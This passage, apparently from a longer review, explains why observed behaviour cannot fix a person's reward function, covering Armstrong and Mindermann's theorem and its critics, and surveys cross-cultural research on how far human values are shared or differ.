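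Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can usually recover a reward function, up to a constant, from two sets of observations. Both sets must reflect the same reward function, under different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. For example, someone who cares little about next year but still goes to the dentist presumably likes something about the visit itself. But observing two discount rates usually requires observing two people, and the theorem then requires them to want the same things. Similar motives in the people observed would therefore make the inference easier, whether or not the observer shared them.

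A known deadline can also help. On the last day, the only future value left to consider is what the ending is worth, so if the observer knows that value, the person's choices reveal the immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues show that the observer can then work backwards, as long as the person could reach every state in time and the rewards don't change from day to day. They warn that in some environments small errors in measuring the policy would produce large errors in the inferred rewards.

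Later work by Joar Skalse and co-authors extends the analysis to other kinds of data and to mistaken assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart using demonstrations, comparisons or other data. An ambiguity that is harmless when a machine uses the reward in the same environment can matter in a new one. Skalse and Abate proved that the standard models are fragile if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions. In the bench example, if γ = 0.9, gaining 9 points on arrival and losing 10 on departure is equivalent to being indifferent to the bench. If γ = 0.5, the loss counts as only 5, so a woman with those rewards would go out of her way to sit there. An observer who assumed 0.9 when the true value was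 0.5 would fail to distinguish her from a woman who was indifferent to the bench.

### When the person makes mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows the planner, the process that turns wants into acts. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and let the planner be any function from reward functions to policies. They also assume the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Watching the person in more environments can't help, because the observer already knows how the person would act there.

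"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To see why, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So if the planner could be anything, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

Suppose Ben eats cake every night. A friend would say he wants to lose weight but can't resist sweet things. The table gives the friend's account and four others that fit the behaviour equally well. The numbers are the rewards for eating the cake and for leaving it.

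| Planner and reward | Eat | Leave | How Ben chooses | What a helper maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's account (p, R) | 0.2 | 1 | Takes the higher-scoring option, but gives in to sweets | Help him leave the cake |
| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | Eats the cake whatever the scores | Anything at all |
| Greedy (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher-scoring option | Bring more cake |
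| Anti-greedy (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower-scoring option | Take the cake away |
| Reversed (−p, −R) | −0.2 | −1 | Takes the lower-scoring option, but gives in to sweets | Make sure he eats it |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The greedy pair looks reasonable here because it describes a man who likes cake, but R_π gives a point to whatever Ben does in every situation. If he trips on the stairs and drops his dinner, the pair implies that he wanted to. In the anti-greedy pair, he always does the worst possible thing. A helper relying on this pair would take the cake away, as the friend would, but would also stop him from seeing his children if he spends his Saturdays with them.

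The reversed pair, (−p, −R), is the most troubling. Given any reward function, the planner −p behaves as p would given the negative of that function, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) and both pairs produce the same behaviour. The reversed pair keeps all the detail of the friend's account but turns every want into its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017 to show that a machine can achieve little by responding cautiously to this uncertainty. A policy's regret is the difference between the reward it collects and the most that any policy could have collected. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible.

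For any reward function R, the machine's regret under R (the reward it fails to collect) and its regret under −R add up to the difference between the best and worst outcomes for R, so at least one of the two must be half that difference or more. Suppose, for example, that eating cake could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Ben, and so could leaving it. The worst regret is then 2 a night. Tossing a coin to decide whether to serve the cake guarantees an expected regret of at most 1, and no other rule guarantees less.

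One conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft thought this part added little to the 2017 paper, which seems fair. Results of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, are common in machine learning, and researchers usually get around them by assuming that simple explanations are more likely than complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's new contribution is the argument that this assumption doesn't solve the problem when inferring wants.

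### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints a description of a thing, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. An observer following Occam's razor would choose the pair of planner and reward function that is simplest by this measure and fits Ben's policy.

Any pair that fits can produce the policy, because a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a programmer who already has the policy can build each degenerate pair from it with a few extra instructions. For the indifferent pair, for instance, the reward is zero and the instruction is "follow the policy". If K stands for complexity and c for the length of a few instructions, then

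K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c for every pair that fits, and K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c

The degenerate pairs therefore have close to the minimum complexity. The reversed pair also has nearly the same complexity as the friend's account, since they differ only by two minus signs.

These results depend on writing the programs in a language that Armstrong and Mindermann call "reasonable", meaning that basic operations such as picking the largest number are short. Someone could invent a language in which the friend's account was the single symbol 0 and everything else was enormously long. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, though ordinary programming languages presumably qualify.

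The size of c also matters, even for pairs "close to the minimum", because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program. If a degenerate pair were just 20 bits longer than the friend's account, it would be about a million times less probable. A reviewer of the draft had a related worry that a large constant would make the result weak, because exponentially many pairs would be about as simple as the degenerate ones.

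So the razor picks the wrong answer only if the sensible pair is noticeably more complicated than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is but have not proved it, and they give three arguments. First, human biases are full of detail. People who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number will pay more or less for a box of chocolates depending on those digits, and a full account of the planner would have to say by how much. Second, people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, so any division into wants and mistakes contains information about whoever made it. Third, thousands of years of study haven't produced a simple recipe for the division.

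They also checked whether other kinds of simplicity would do better. Penalising programs that run slowly doesn't eliminate the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy does. It doesn't eliminate the greedy and anti-greedy pairs either, if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero. Requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy pair.

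### The objection from physics

Critics have objected that the same reasoning would defeat Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws applied to initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain a policy by a planner applied to a reward function. Physics also has degenerate explanations, such as an empty void as the initial conditions and a single law that exactly this history happens. A programmer could build that explanation from the true one with a few extra instructions, so its complexity is also close to the minimum. Yet hardly anyone concludes that physicists can't use Occam's razor.

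The critics also point out that the arguments for the conjecture make the wrong comparison. The friend's account of Ben may be very complicated, but Ben is complicated too, and the relevant question is whether there is any shorter way to specify everything he would do. The shortest program for his behaviour might itself represent what he wants and the flawed way he goes about getting it. A degenerate pair built from that program would then contain the friend's account and be slightly longer than it.

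Armstrong points out in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that two accounts of a person's wants can make identical predictions, yet a machine that acts on one will do very different things from a machine that acts on the other. Physical theories with identical predictions don't raise this problem. Someone who believed that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts would lose nothing in practice, because the predictions would always match Einstein's. A reader's example under the post shows how harmful the difference could be with wants. One machine concludes that a man would rather do without coffee and drinks it by mistake. Another concludes that he would like heroin, since people who try it tend to want more, and that he avoids it by mistake. Both predict that he will drink coffee and avoid heroin.

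The critics reply that physicists want not only predictions but also answers about what would have happened if things had been different, and a law that history happens exactly as it did gives absurd answers to such questions. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what Ben would do in every possible situation. A physicist with equivalent knowledge could answer every question about what would have happened, but the observer still wouldn't know whether Ben's cake was a mistake.

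Occam's razor probably also works better in physics because the universe may run on a few simple laws, so the simplest description could well be the true one. It is less likely that a brain contains a reward function and a separate planner. If wants and habits are mixed together in the brain, many ways of dividing them will be about equally simple, and it would be a coincidence if the division people endorse were the simplest.

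The critics are right that the conjecture is unproven, and the paper's title claims more than its proofs establish. Their objection is weaker against the reversed pair, which consists of a mind that seeks high scores and one that seeks low scores with the signs flipped. A program can represent either mind, and neither program is naturally shorter. A machine that prefers simpler programs might therefore correctly list the things Ben cares about but be unable to tell which he wants and which he wants to avoid.

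### From shared assumptions to innate ones

The theorems apply to people as much as to machines. Yet people agree about one another's mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must use "shared priors, beyond simplicity, that are not learned from observations".

This argument has the same form as Tooby and Cosmides's metaculture argument but is stronger in one way. Tooby and Cosmides reason about a child with limited experience, so an empiricist can reply that she will learn the rest later. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even unlimited experience of behaviour would not be enough to infer what someone wants.

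The theorems concern only dividing behaviour into wants and the process that pursues them. They don't cover words, gestures or customs, and they don't show that the extra assumptions come from an evolved design.

Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence suggests that at least some of these assumptions are cultural. They argue that the sensible pair is complicated by citing a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite how often people agree as evidence that people share assumptions. These findings are compatible, since people might agree that nobody wants to trip on the stairs but disagree about whether a man who works every weekend is making a mistake. But assumptions that differ between countries are unlikely to be innate, so the more of the division varies in this way, the less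 of it can come from a universal human design.

"Not learned from observations" also covers more than "innate". In the theorems, the observations are of another agent's policy, and people have other sources.

A child feels her own thirst rather than inferring it from her behaviour, and she can see what she does about it, so she has some access to both the want and the act. When Mary walks to the fountain, the child can suppose that Mary feels the same. Watching Mary can't strictly prove this, but the child might conclude it through the same general habit that leads her to expect the next dog to bark like the last one. Her wants would need to resemble other people's, and some of those wants are surely innate, but she wouldn't need innate knowledge of what other people want.

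What people say about their wants is just more behaviour, according to *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020). If Ben tells his friend that he wishes he could stop eating cake, a machine could predict every word and still treat him as a perfectly rational man who makes such remarks because they get him sympathy. People already interpret politicians this way. The same holds even if the machine has read every book and knows the policy of every human being. A library therefore can't supply normative assumptions unless the machine has some reason to take at least part of the text as honest.

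That reason might be quite small. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, programmers label a few examples, such as a clear case of bias, and the machine generalises from them well enough to understand the descriptions of wants and mistakes in psychology papers and novels. It can then learn from all such writing. In his pessimistic scenario, wants and mistakes are too entangled for this to work. He thinks, for instance, that being influenced by an irrelevant number is formally very close to having a taste for something. A machine that learned from a few labels might go wrong as soon as it reached unlabelled cases, and more intelligence wouldn't help, because the examples would leave the boundary between wants and mistakes unclear.

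In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggested that the machine could compare what people do with what they approve of. Someone who treats job applicants differently according to race may condemn doing so when asked. If a want affects both action and approval but a bias affects mainly action, differences between action and approval are evidence about the bias. This comparison could reduce the number of examples the machine needs, but it would still require normative assumptions, because the machine would have to be told that approval is often the better guide to what people want.

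Two minds can behave identically but work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting as if he has it. She stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to lose to flatter Bob, and have concluded from his confidence that she will. If Alice were a computer program, a reader could look for the line of code that determines whether she stays in when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But the reader would need to know what each variable stands for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. Still, facts about brains are evidence that the theorems leave out, and neuroscientists don't get them from an inherited theory of other minds.

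Philosophers had been working on a similar problem for decades. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and Quine held that no amount of evidence about what people say and do would settle the translation. Donald Davidson replied in effect that interpreters can't begin without a principle of charity, which means treating other people as mostly right about the world and mostly consistent. He saw charity as a condition for interpreting anyone, rather than a guess about human psychology that could turn out false. If no charitable reading fit someone's noises and movements, we would have no reason to think that the person had beliefs or wants at all.

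David Lewis stated the problem much as Armstrong and Mindermann do. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974) he supposes that an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis lists constraints on an acceptable answer. Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does and be roughly the ones that someone with his history ought to have. In 1983 Lewis gave an example of a desire that the constraints should exclude: to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks.

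Lewis's constraints would exclude every degenerate pair, because a man's desires and actions don't make sense together if he wants nothing, wants to do exactly what he happens to do, or fails at everything he attempts. They should exclude the reversed pair for the same reason. These rules don't have to be innate. A programmer could write them down, or a child could pick them up from adults who interpret her charitably. But an interpreter can't apply the rule that Karl should want what someone with his history ought to want without knowing what that is, and Lewis expects interpreters to draw on their own sense of it. A human interpreter might well get that sense from human nature, while a machine would have to get it from people in some other way.

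### Whether there is a fact to find

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong discusses how humans interpret behaviour, and his view is closer to Tooby and Cosmides's than the theorems require. He starts from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats something as a rational agent because this helps to predict it. For example, treating a chess program as though it wants to win is a good way to guess its next move. Armstrong describes a second attitude, the preference stance, which people take to find out what someone wants so that they can help. He argues that evolution gave humans an "empathy machine" for this, and that they mistake its output for a plain fact about the world because it also helps them predict one another and nearly everyone's version gives similar results.

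Armstrong argues that a mind without this equipment would find it simpler to assume that people are fully rational. He imagines a superintelligent AI that has every video feed and all of social science, predicts people perfectly, and still concludes that they never make mistakes. In his view the AI would not be wrong, because "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation that someone chooses for a purpose.

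A reader with the username Veedrac disagreed. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and thinks anybody who denied this would be mistaken about the state of the world. The numbers in a reward function may be arbitrary, but they still represent something, just as a temperature scale can run upwards or downwards while boiling water is still hotter than ice. On this view, the reversed pair either states the same facts with the signs flipped or falsely describes the person as enjoying pain. Armstrong replied that an outside observer would find no specific set of preferences objectively, but that people do have preferences subjectively, which he thought was enough.

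The theorems establish that behaviour is insufficient evidence of what someone wants. This holds whether wants are facts that behaviour fails to reveal or interpretations that observers add, so the theorems don't settle which view is right. Veedrac's position seems more plausible for agony than for ordinary choices. Ben surely doesn't want to be in pain, but he may have no settled view about whether tonight's cake is a pleasure or a lapse, and then there may be nothing definite for an observer to discover.

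The disagreement also matters less to a designer than it may seem, because on either view a machine needs some information that it can't get from behaviour alone, and neither view requires that information to be innate in the machine. A couple of bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs. Other pairs that are almost as bad would remain, and the theorems don't show how many labelled examples it would take to exclude them. That number depends on how clearly people's wants can be distinguished from their mistakes.

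## What surveys and fieldwork show about how far values differ

A machine would have less to learn about each new person if people everywhere wanted much the same things. Anthropologists and psychologists have studied how similar people's values are by reading ethnographies (detailed accounts of a society by someone who has lived in it), sending out questionnaires and paying people to play simple games. In most of the societies studied, people approve of the same broad aims, such as helping relatives and returning favours. They differ much more over what those aims require and which should take priority when they conflict.

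### A list of universals

The anthropologist Donald Brown was at first sceptical of human universals. In *Human Universals (1991)*, a short retrospective on his book of that name, Brown (2017) recalls losing a bet against a colleague, Donald Symons, who had claimed that some sex differences in sexual behaviour exist everywhere. Around the same time, new fieldwork was overturning some famous supposed exceptions to universals. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had claimed that the Hopi of Arizona had no sense of time, and Ekkehart Malotki refuted him in 1983. Brown compiled the features that every society appeared to have into an ethnography of an imaginary "Universal People", who gossip, adorn their bodies, favour their own group and return favours.

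In a later essay, *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, Brown (2004) defines universals as features that all known peoples share "so far as the record has been examined". He admits that most sampling behind such claims has not been rigorous. The headnote to an online copy, *donald e. browns list of human universals*, describes the entries as mainly "surface" universals of behaviour and speech that ethnographers had noted. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) point out in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that Brown's book gives no data, so they treat its claims as hypotheses. Brown would now reconsider at least one entry, the Oedipus complex.

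Many entries are also too general to guide behaviour. The list includes etiquette, hospitality and sexual modesty, but a visitor who knows only that every society has standards of modesty still doesn't know what to wear.

### Rankings of values in 63 nations

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a questionnaire that measures values more systematically. People rate 56 or 57 items, such as honesty, wealth and social justice, as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Researchers then average the ratings of related items to score ten types of value. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compares results from three sets of respondents, covering 63 nations in total: 13 roughly representative samples, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and about 19,000 students in 54.

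Benevolence, which covers being helpful, honest and loyal to people one is close to, came first in all three sets. Self-direction (choosing one's own course) and universalism (concern for everyone, including strangers) came next. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism were in the middle, followed by stimulation and tradition, and power came last in all three sets.

Schwartz and Bardi then compared each nation's ten averages with those of the other nations. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of averages rose and fell together perfectly. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The order also seems not to depend on the exact questions, because they repeatedly split the items in half at random and the two halves gave similar results.

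The exceptions were mostly African. The mean correlation was 0.80 for African teachers and 0.73 for African students, and every black African sample ranked conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Some of the gap may be noise, since the answers in six samples, including ones from Fiji, Nigeria and Uganda, didn't distinguish several of the value types from one another. But random answering wouldn't produce the same top value in sample after sample. The 13 representative samples were unlikely to show this pattern, because the only African one consisted of white employees in Midrand, South Africa.

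High correlations can also hide real disagreement. The average teacher and the average student ranked values almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, yet their ratings differed significantly on eight of the ten types of value. Averages also hide differences among individuals, so a nation could match the world average while its citizens disagreed widely. And people might rate honesty highly because it sounds good. Schwartz and Bardi reply that ratings on this questionnaire predict some behaviour, including how people vote and which medical specialty they choose.

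### Seven rules in 60 societies

Curry and colleagues tested whether people everywhere approve of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others do, to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. They predicted that no society would consider any of these morally bad.

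The researchers searched ethnographies of 60 societies from a stratified random sample designed to limit the number of closely related cultures. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms. Two of the researchers coded them all, and a third person who didn't know the hypothesis checked the relevant ones. Of the 962 judgements they found about the seven behaviours, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired a man who stole openly because it showed that he feared nobody.

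Evidence of approval was much more common for some behaviours than for others:

| Behaviour | Share of the 60 societies with evidence that people approved |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% |
| Helping kin | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% |
| Being brave | 53% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% |

Ethnographers mostly weren't looking for these rules, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of them, so the low figures don't show that people elsewhere disapproved or were indifferent. Fairness was also hard to identify because writers often praised sharing without saying whether it settled a dispute. At first, the coders often disagreed about which passages to count.

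The method also made agreement somewhat easy to find, since a passage that only mentioned "property rights" counted as approval of respecting property. The theory can also explain away some counterexamples, because it allows people to condemn one form of cooperation when it obstructs a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a published comment on the study, wondered what would count as a refutation. Still, the coders looked for societies that condemned any of the seven behaviours and found none, which is evidence against the view that a society can come to value anything.

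Ethnographers' paragraphs could not show how strongly people held each rule or which rule prevailed in a conflict. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, gives an example from within a single tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both men valued family and justice, but a machine advising the son would need information about which man the son agreed with.

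People who endorse the same rule can also disagree about what it means. In another commentary, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Societies coded as valuing respect for property can differ even more. Curry and colleagues mention that societies varied in who could own what, and that in some of them people could own one another. In those societies, respecting property could mean returning a runaway slave.

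In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the research to 196 more societies. They compiled lists of words associated with keeping or breaking each rule, then had a computer count them in the ethnographies. They again found evidence of most of the rules in most of the 256 societies, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. Word counts are a cruder measure than human reading. The researchers had to leave out "own", for example, because a writer might be discussing "her own family". Since they started with the seven rules, they also could not have discovered an eighth. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead derives its categories from traditional lists of acts believed to bring divine punishment, because it is doubtful that ready-made categories capture everything non-Western societies care about.

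### Where people differ

In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists had been generalising about humanity from an unusual part of it. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12% of the world's people. They called such societies WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and collected findings on which their members are outliers. One was that the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, seemed to fool Americans far more than San foragers in the Kalahari. But Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argued in 2025 that the illusion is probably not a product of culture, partly because some animals are also subject to it.

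Henrich had earlier led a group that took economic games to 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so they would offer very little. Henrich and colleagues reported in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) that no society behaved like this, but the societies differed far more than university students in different countries had. On average, the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26% and almost never refused an offer, while the whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia, offered 58%.

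Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half. The researchers connected this to local gift-giving customs, under which accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver. The players may have refused the offers because they wanted to avoid this obligation, but an observer who assumed that everyone wants more money would call their refusals mistakes.

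People also differ over how much intentions matter. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues told short stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village. In each story, a character hit someone, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he meant to do it or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or he had a reason not to do it. Listeners rated how bad the act was, how much he should be punished and how it would affect his reputation.

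Overall, the odds of a judgement one point harsher on the five-point scale were about five times as high when the act was intentional. They were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for the food taboo. Intent had the largest effect in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village, and made no significant difference overall among the Himba of Namibia and the people of Yasawa, in Fiji. The figures for individual societies are rough, because each society had only about 32 participants, who each heard four of these stories.

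People in Yasawa may still understand intentions. Barrett and colleagues mention that other researchers have reported norms in that part of the Pacific against speculating about other people's reasons. Astuti and Bloch (2015) describe a similar case from Madagascar in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*. Villagers there say that incest brings disaster even if the couple didn't know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. But they consider intentions when they discuss other wrongs, and they understand the difference between knowing and unknowing incest. They treat blame and the threat to society as separate questions. Europeans do something similar when they fine a driver who honestly misread a parking sign.

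The largest studies have asked people to judge imaginary accidents. Edmond Awad and colleagues built the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. By 2018 they had collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, but the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Taiwan. The visitors were volunteers with internet access, and many were young, educated men.

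In a second study, published in 2020, Awad and colleagues asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about three ways to save five workers from a runaway trolley. On average, 81% approved of diverting it onto a side track where it would kill one person. Approval fell to 72% when the side track looped back, so that only hitting the person would stop the trolley, and to 51% when someone had to push a large man off a bridge to stop it. The three options ranked in the same order in every country, although approval levels differed. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (2016) likewise found that Russians and Westerners both judged harm worse when it was the means to a good end, when it resulted from action rather than inaction, and when it involved physical contact. People in small-scale societies may accept such sacrifices more readily than Western samples suggest. *Small-scale utilitarianism*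 (2021) reports high acceptance among farmers in Nicaragua.

In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms for whether a particular behaviour is appropriate in a particular situation. Societies whose members put more weight on care and liberty than on purity were more permissive overall but stricter about behaviour that might bother other people. Norms were generally more permissive than in data from twenty years earlier, though not for the most vulgar and inconsiderate acts. Human nature can't have changed much in twenty years, so a learner would have to keep its knowledge of such norms up to date.

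### How much of the difference lies between countries

To measure how far values differ between countries, researchers partition the variance, which means dividing the total variation among people into a part between countries and a part within them. Comparing only national averages can make countries' values look completely different, because averages leave out the variation within each country.

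Suppose three people in country A score 2, 5 and 8 for patience, and three people in country B score 4, 7 and 10. The averages are 5 and 7, and the average for all six is 6. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For all six people it is

(16 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 16) / 6 = 7

The variance within each country is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. The remaining 1 comes from the distance between each country's average and the overall average. Differences between countries therefore account for 1/7 of the variance, or about 14%, and differences among people in the same country account for the other 86%. In three of the nine possible pairs of one person from each country, the person from A is more patient.

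In large international surveys, the country people live in explains only a small share of the variation in their values. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz examined several such surveys in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011) and found that differences between countries accounted for only about a tenth of the variance in people's values on average. They concluded that conformity was the only type of value that looked like a good candidate for a meaning shared within each culture. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Armin Falk and colleagues reported results from the Global Preference Survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. Country accounted for 13.5% of the variance in patience, 12.3% in altruism, 12.0% in returning favours, 9.0% in willingness to take risks, 8.2% in trust and 7.0% in readiness to punish unfair treatment.

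These shares somewhat understate the importance of country, because careless answers and misread questions mostly add to the variation within countries. A small share can also have large consequences. In the example, one of the three people in A scores above 6, compared with two of the three in B. If each country voted on a policy that appealed only to people above 6, it would fail in A and pass in B.

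A partition of variance also can't measure how much people have in common. If everyone in the world gave honesty the top rating, there would be no variance to divide, so the most widely shared value would not show up in the analysis. A partition can't explain why people in the same country differ, either. The 86% combines the effects of genes, upbringing and luck, and separating them takes other methods, such as twin studies.

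### From found everywhere to innate

Brown (2004) traces universals to three causes, only one of which is the design of the human mind. Some universals are useful inventions that the earliest humans already had and took with them wherever they went, with making tools, using fire and cooking as well-attested examples. Others reflect physical facts. For instance, many unrelated languages call the pupil of the eye something like "little person", probably because anyone who looks closely into someone's eye sees a small reflection of themselves, which would explain the name without an innate idea of a little person.

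Values could also become universal because every society faces the same basic problems, and those that fail to solve them don't last. Schwartz and Bardi explain their ranking partly in this way. They argue that groups need cooperation most, then effort and new ideas, then some room for members to please themselves, which would explain why benevolence ranks at the top and power at the bottom. They also appeal to human nature, but their data can't separate the two explanations. Alfano and colleagues say their theory doesn't depend on whether the cause is innate sentiments, inherited norms or institutions. The 961 favourable judgements therefore support the claim that people everywhere approve of cooperation, but they don't show that this approval is innate.

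Shared ancestry and contact are harder to rule out. The scientist Francis Galton pointed out in the 1880s that two societies with the same custom are not two independent pieces of evidence if one copied the other or both inherited it. Curry and colleagues chose their sample to reduce this problem but concede that they didn't eliminate it. Half of their sources also date from 1967 or later, after missionaries, traders or colonial officials had reached most of the world's societies.

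Schwartz and Bardi tested for copying between neighbours. If values spread that way, nations should resemble others in their region more than they resemble the world average. This was true in Africa, but elsewhere the correlations within regions were only about 0.01 higher than those with the world average. The test can't detect influences that reached every region. Teachers and students everywhere have spent years in similar schools, and if schooling teaches people to value self-direction, it would raise both correlations equally. Neighbours may have become more important since then. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) that between 1981 and 2022 national values grew further apart globally but more alike within regions.

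Broad categories can also make very different practices look like one universal value. If "respecting property" covers both a forager's bow and a planter's slaves, its presence in 90% of societies is weak evidence for an innate respect for property. The stable order of the three trolley cases is harder to explain away. Few people have ever needed a rule about loops in railway tracks, so it is difficult to see how one could have spread to 42 countries. An innate aversion to using violence as a means would explain the order well, but so would ordinary learning, since children everywhere get into trouble for pushing people.

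### From variable to learned

Variation doesn't prove that a value is learned, because the same psychology may respond differently to different conditions, which Tooby and Cosmides call evoked culture. Brown mentions evidence that people judge beauty against the average of the faces they have seen. If so, the same mechanism would produce different standards of beauty in different places. Motives can also conflict, as when people who fast together ignore their hunger because they want their companions' approval.

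Some rules of moral judgement may be shared across societies. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) covered five small-scale societies and two others, and reported that people generally condemned a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (2022) found the same tendency in Seoul and Los Angeles, to roughly the same degree. Two people who follow this rule but live under different authorities will condemn different acts, and a survey of the acts alone would miss the rule they share.

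The economic games could be another case of evoked culture. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation with people outside the family. This fits both evoked culture and the view that people in trading societies teach one another norms for dealing with strangers. Henrich and colleagues found that, within a society, differences in people's wealth, age or experience of markets didn't consistently predict how they played. Those differences should have mattered if each person were responding to their own circumstances, so the result favours norms that people learn from their group. It isn't conclusive, because an evolved psychology might respond to conditions in the whole group.

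The 2020 trolley study's finding also has two possible explanations. People were less willing to sacrifice one person to save five in countries where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. They may have worked out for themselves that making such a sacrifice would lose them the trust of friends they can't replace, or they may have learned the attitude from their elders. Following people who move to a country where relationships are easier or harder to change would help to distinguish these explanations. Their attitudes should change soon after the move if they worked them out for themselves, and more slowly if they learned them from their elders.

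### What a learner could do with this

The observed range of human values is far narrower than the imaginable one, which is enough to help a learner. But no survey can establish a strict limit on how much values can vary, because there could always be a society that nobody has studied.

There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to rank Schwartz's ten types of value. Suppose a machine assumes that every group ranks benevolence, self-direction and universalism in the top three, in any order, and stimulation, tradition and power in the bottom three. That leaves 6 × 24 × 6 = 864 rankings, or one in 4,200. But the assumption would be wrong about every black African sample in the study, since all of them put conformity first, and no amount of evidence could correct the machine. If it instead treated unusual rankings as improbable, enough evidence could still change its estimate.

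The machine can get those probabilities from data. In the patience example, country B has an average of 7 and a variance of 6, so the machine should guess 7 for a newcomer from there before observing her. If she then gives an answer that suggests a score of 3, and such answers also have an error variance of 6, the machine should weight the answer and the national average equally and move its estimate to 5. For someone from country A who gave the same answer, the estimate would be 4. After ten independent answers averaging 3, the estimates would be about 3.4 for the person from B and 3.2 for the person from A, so the country the machine started from would hardly matter.

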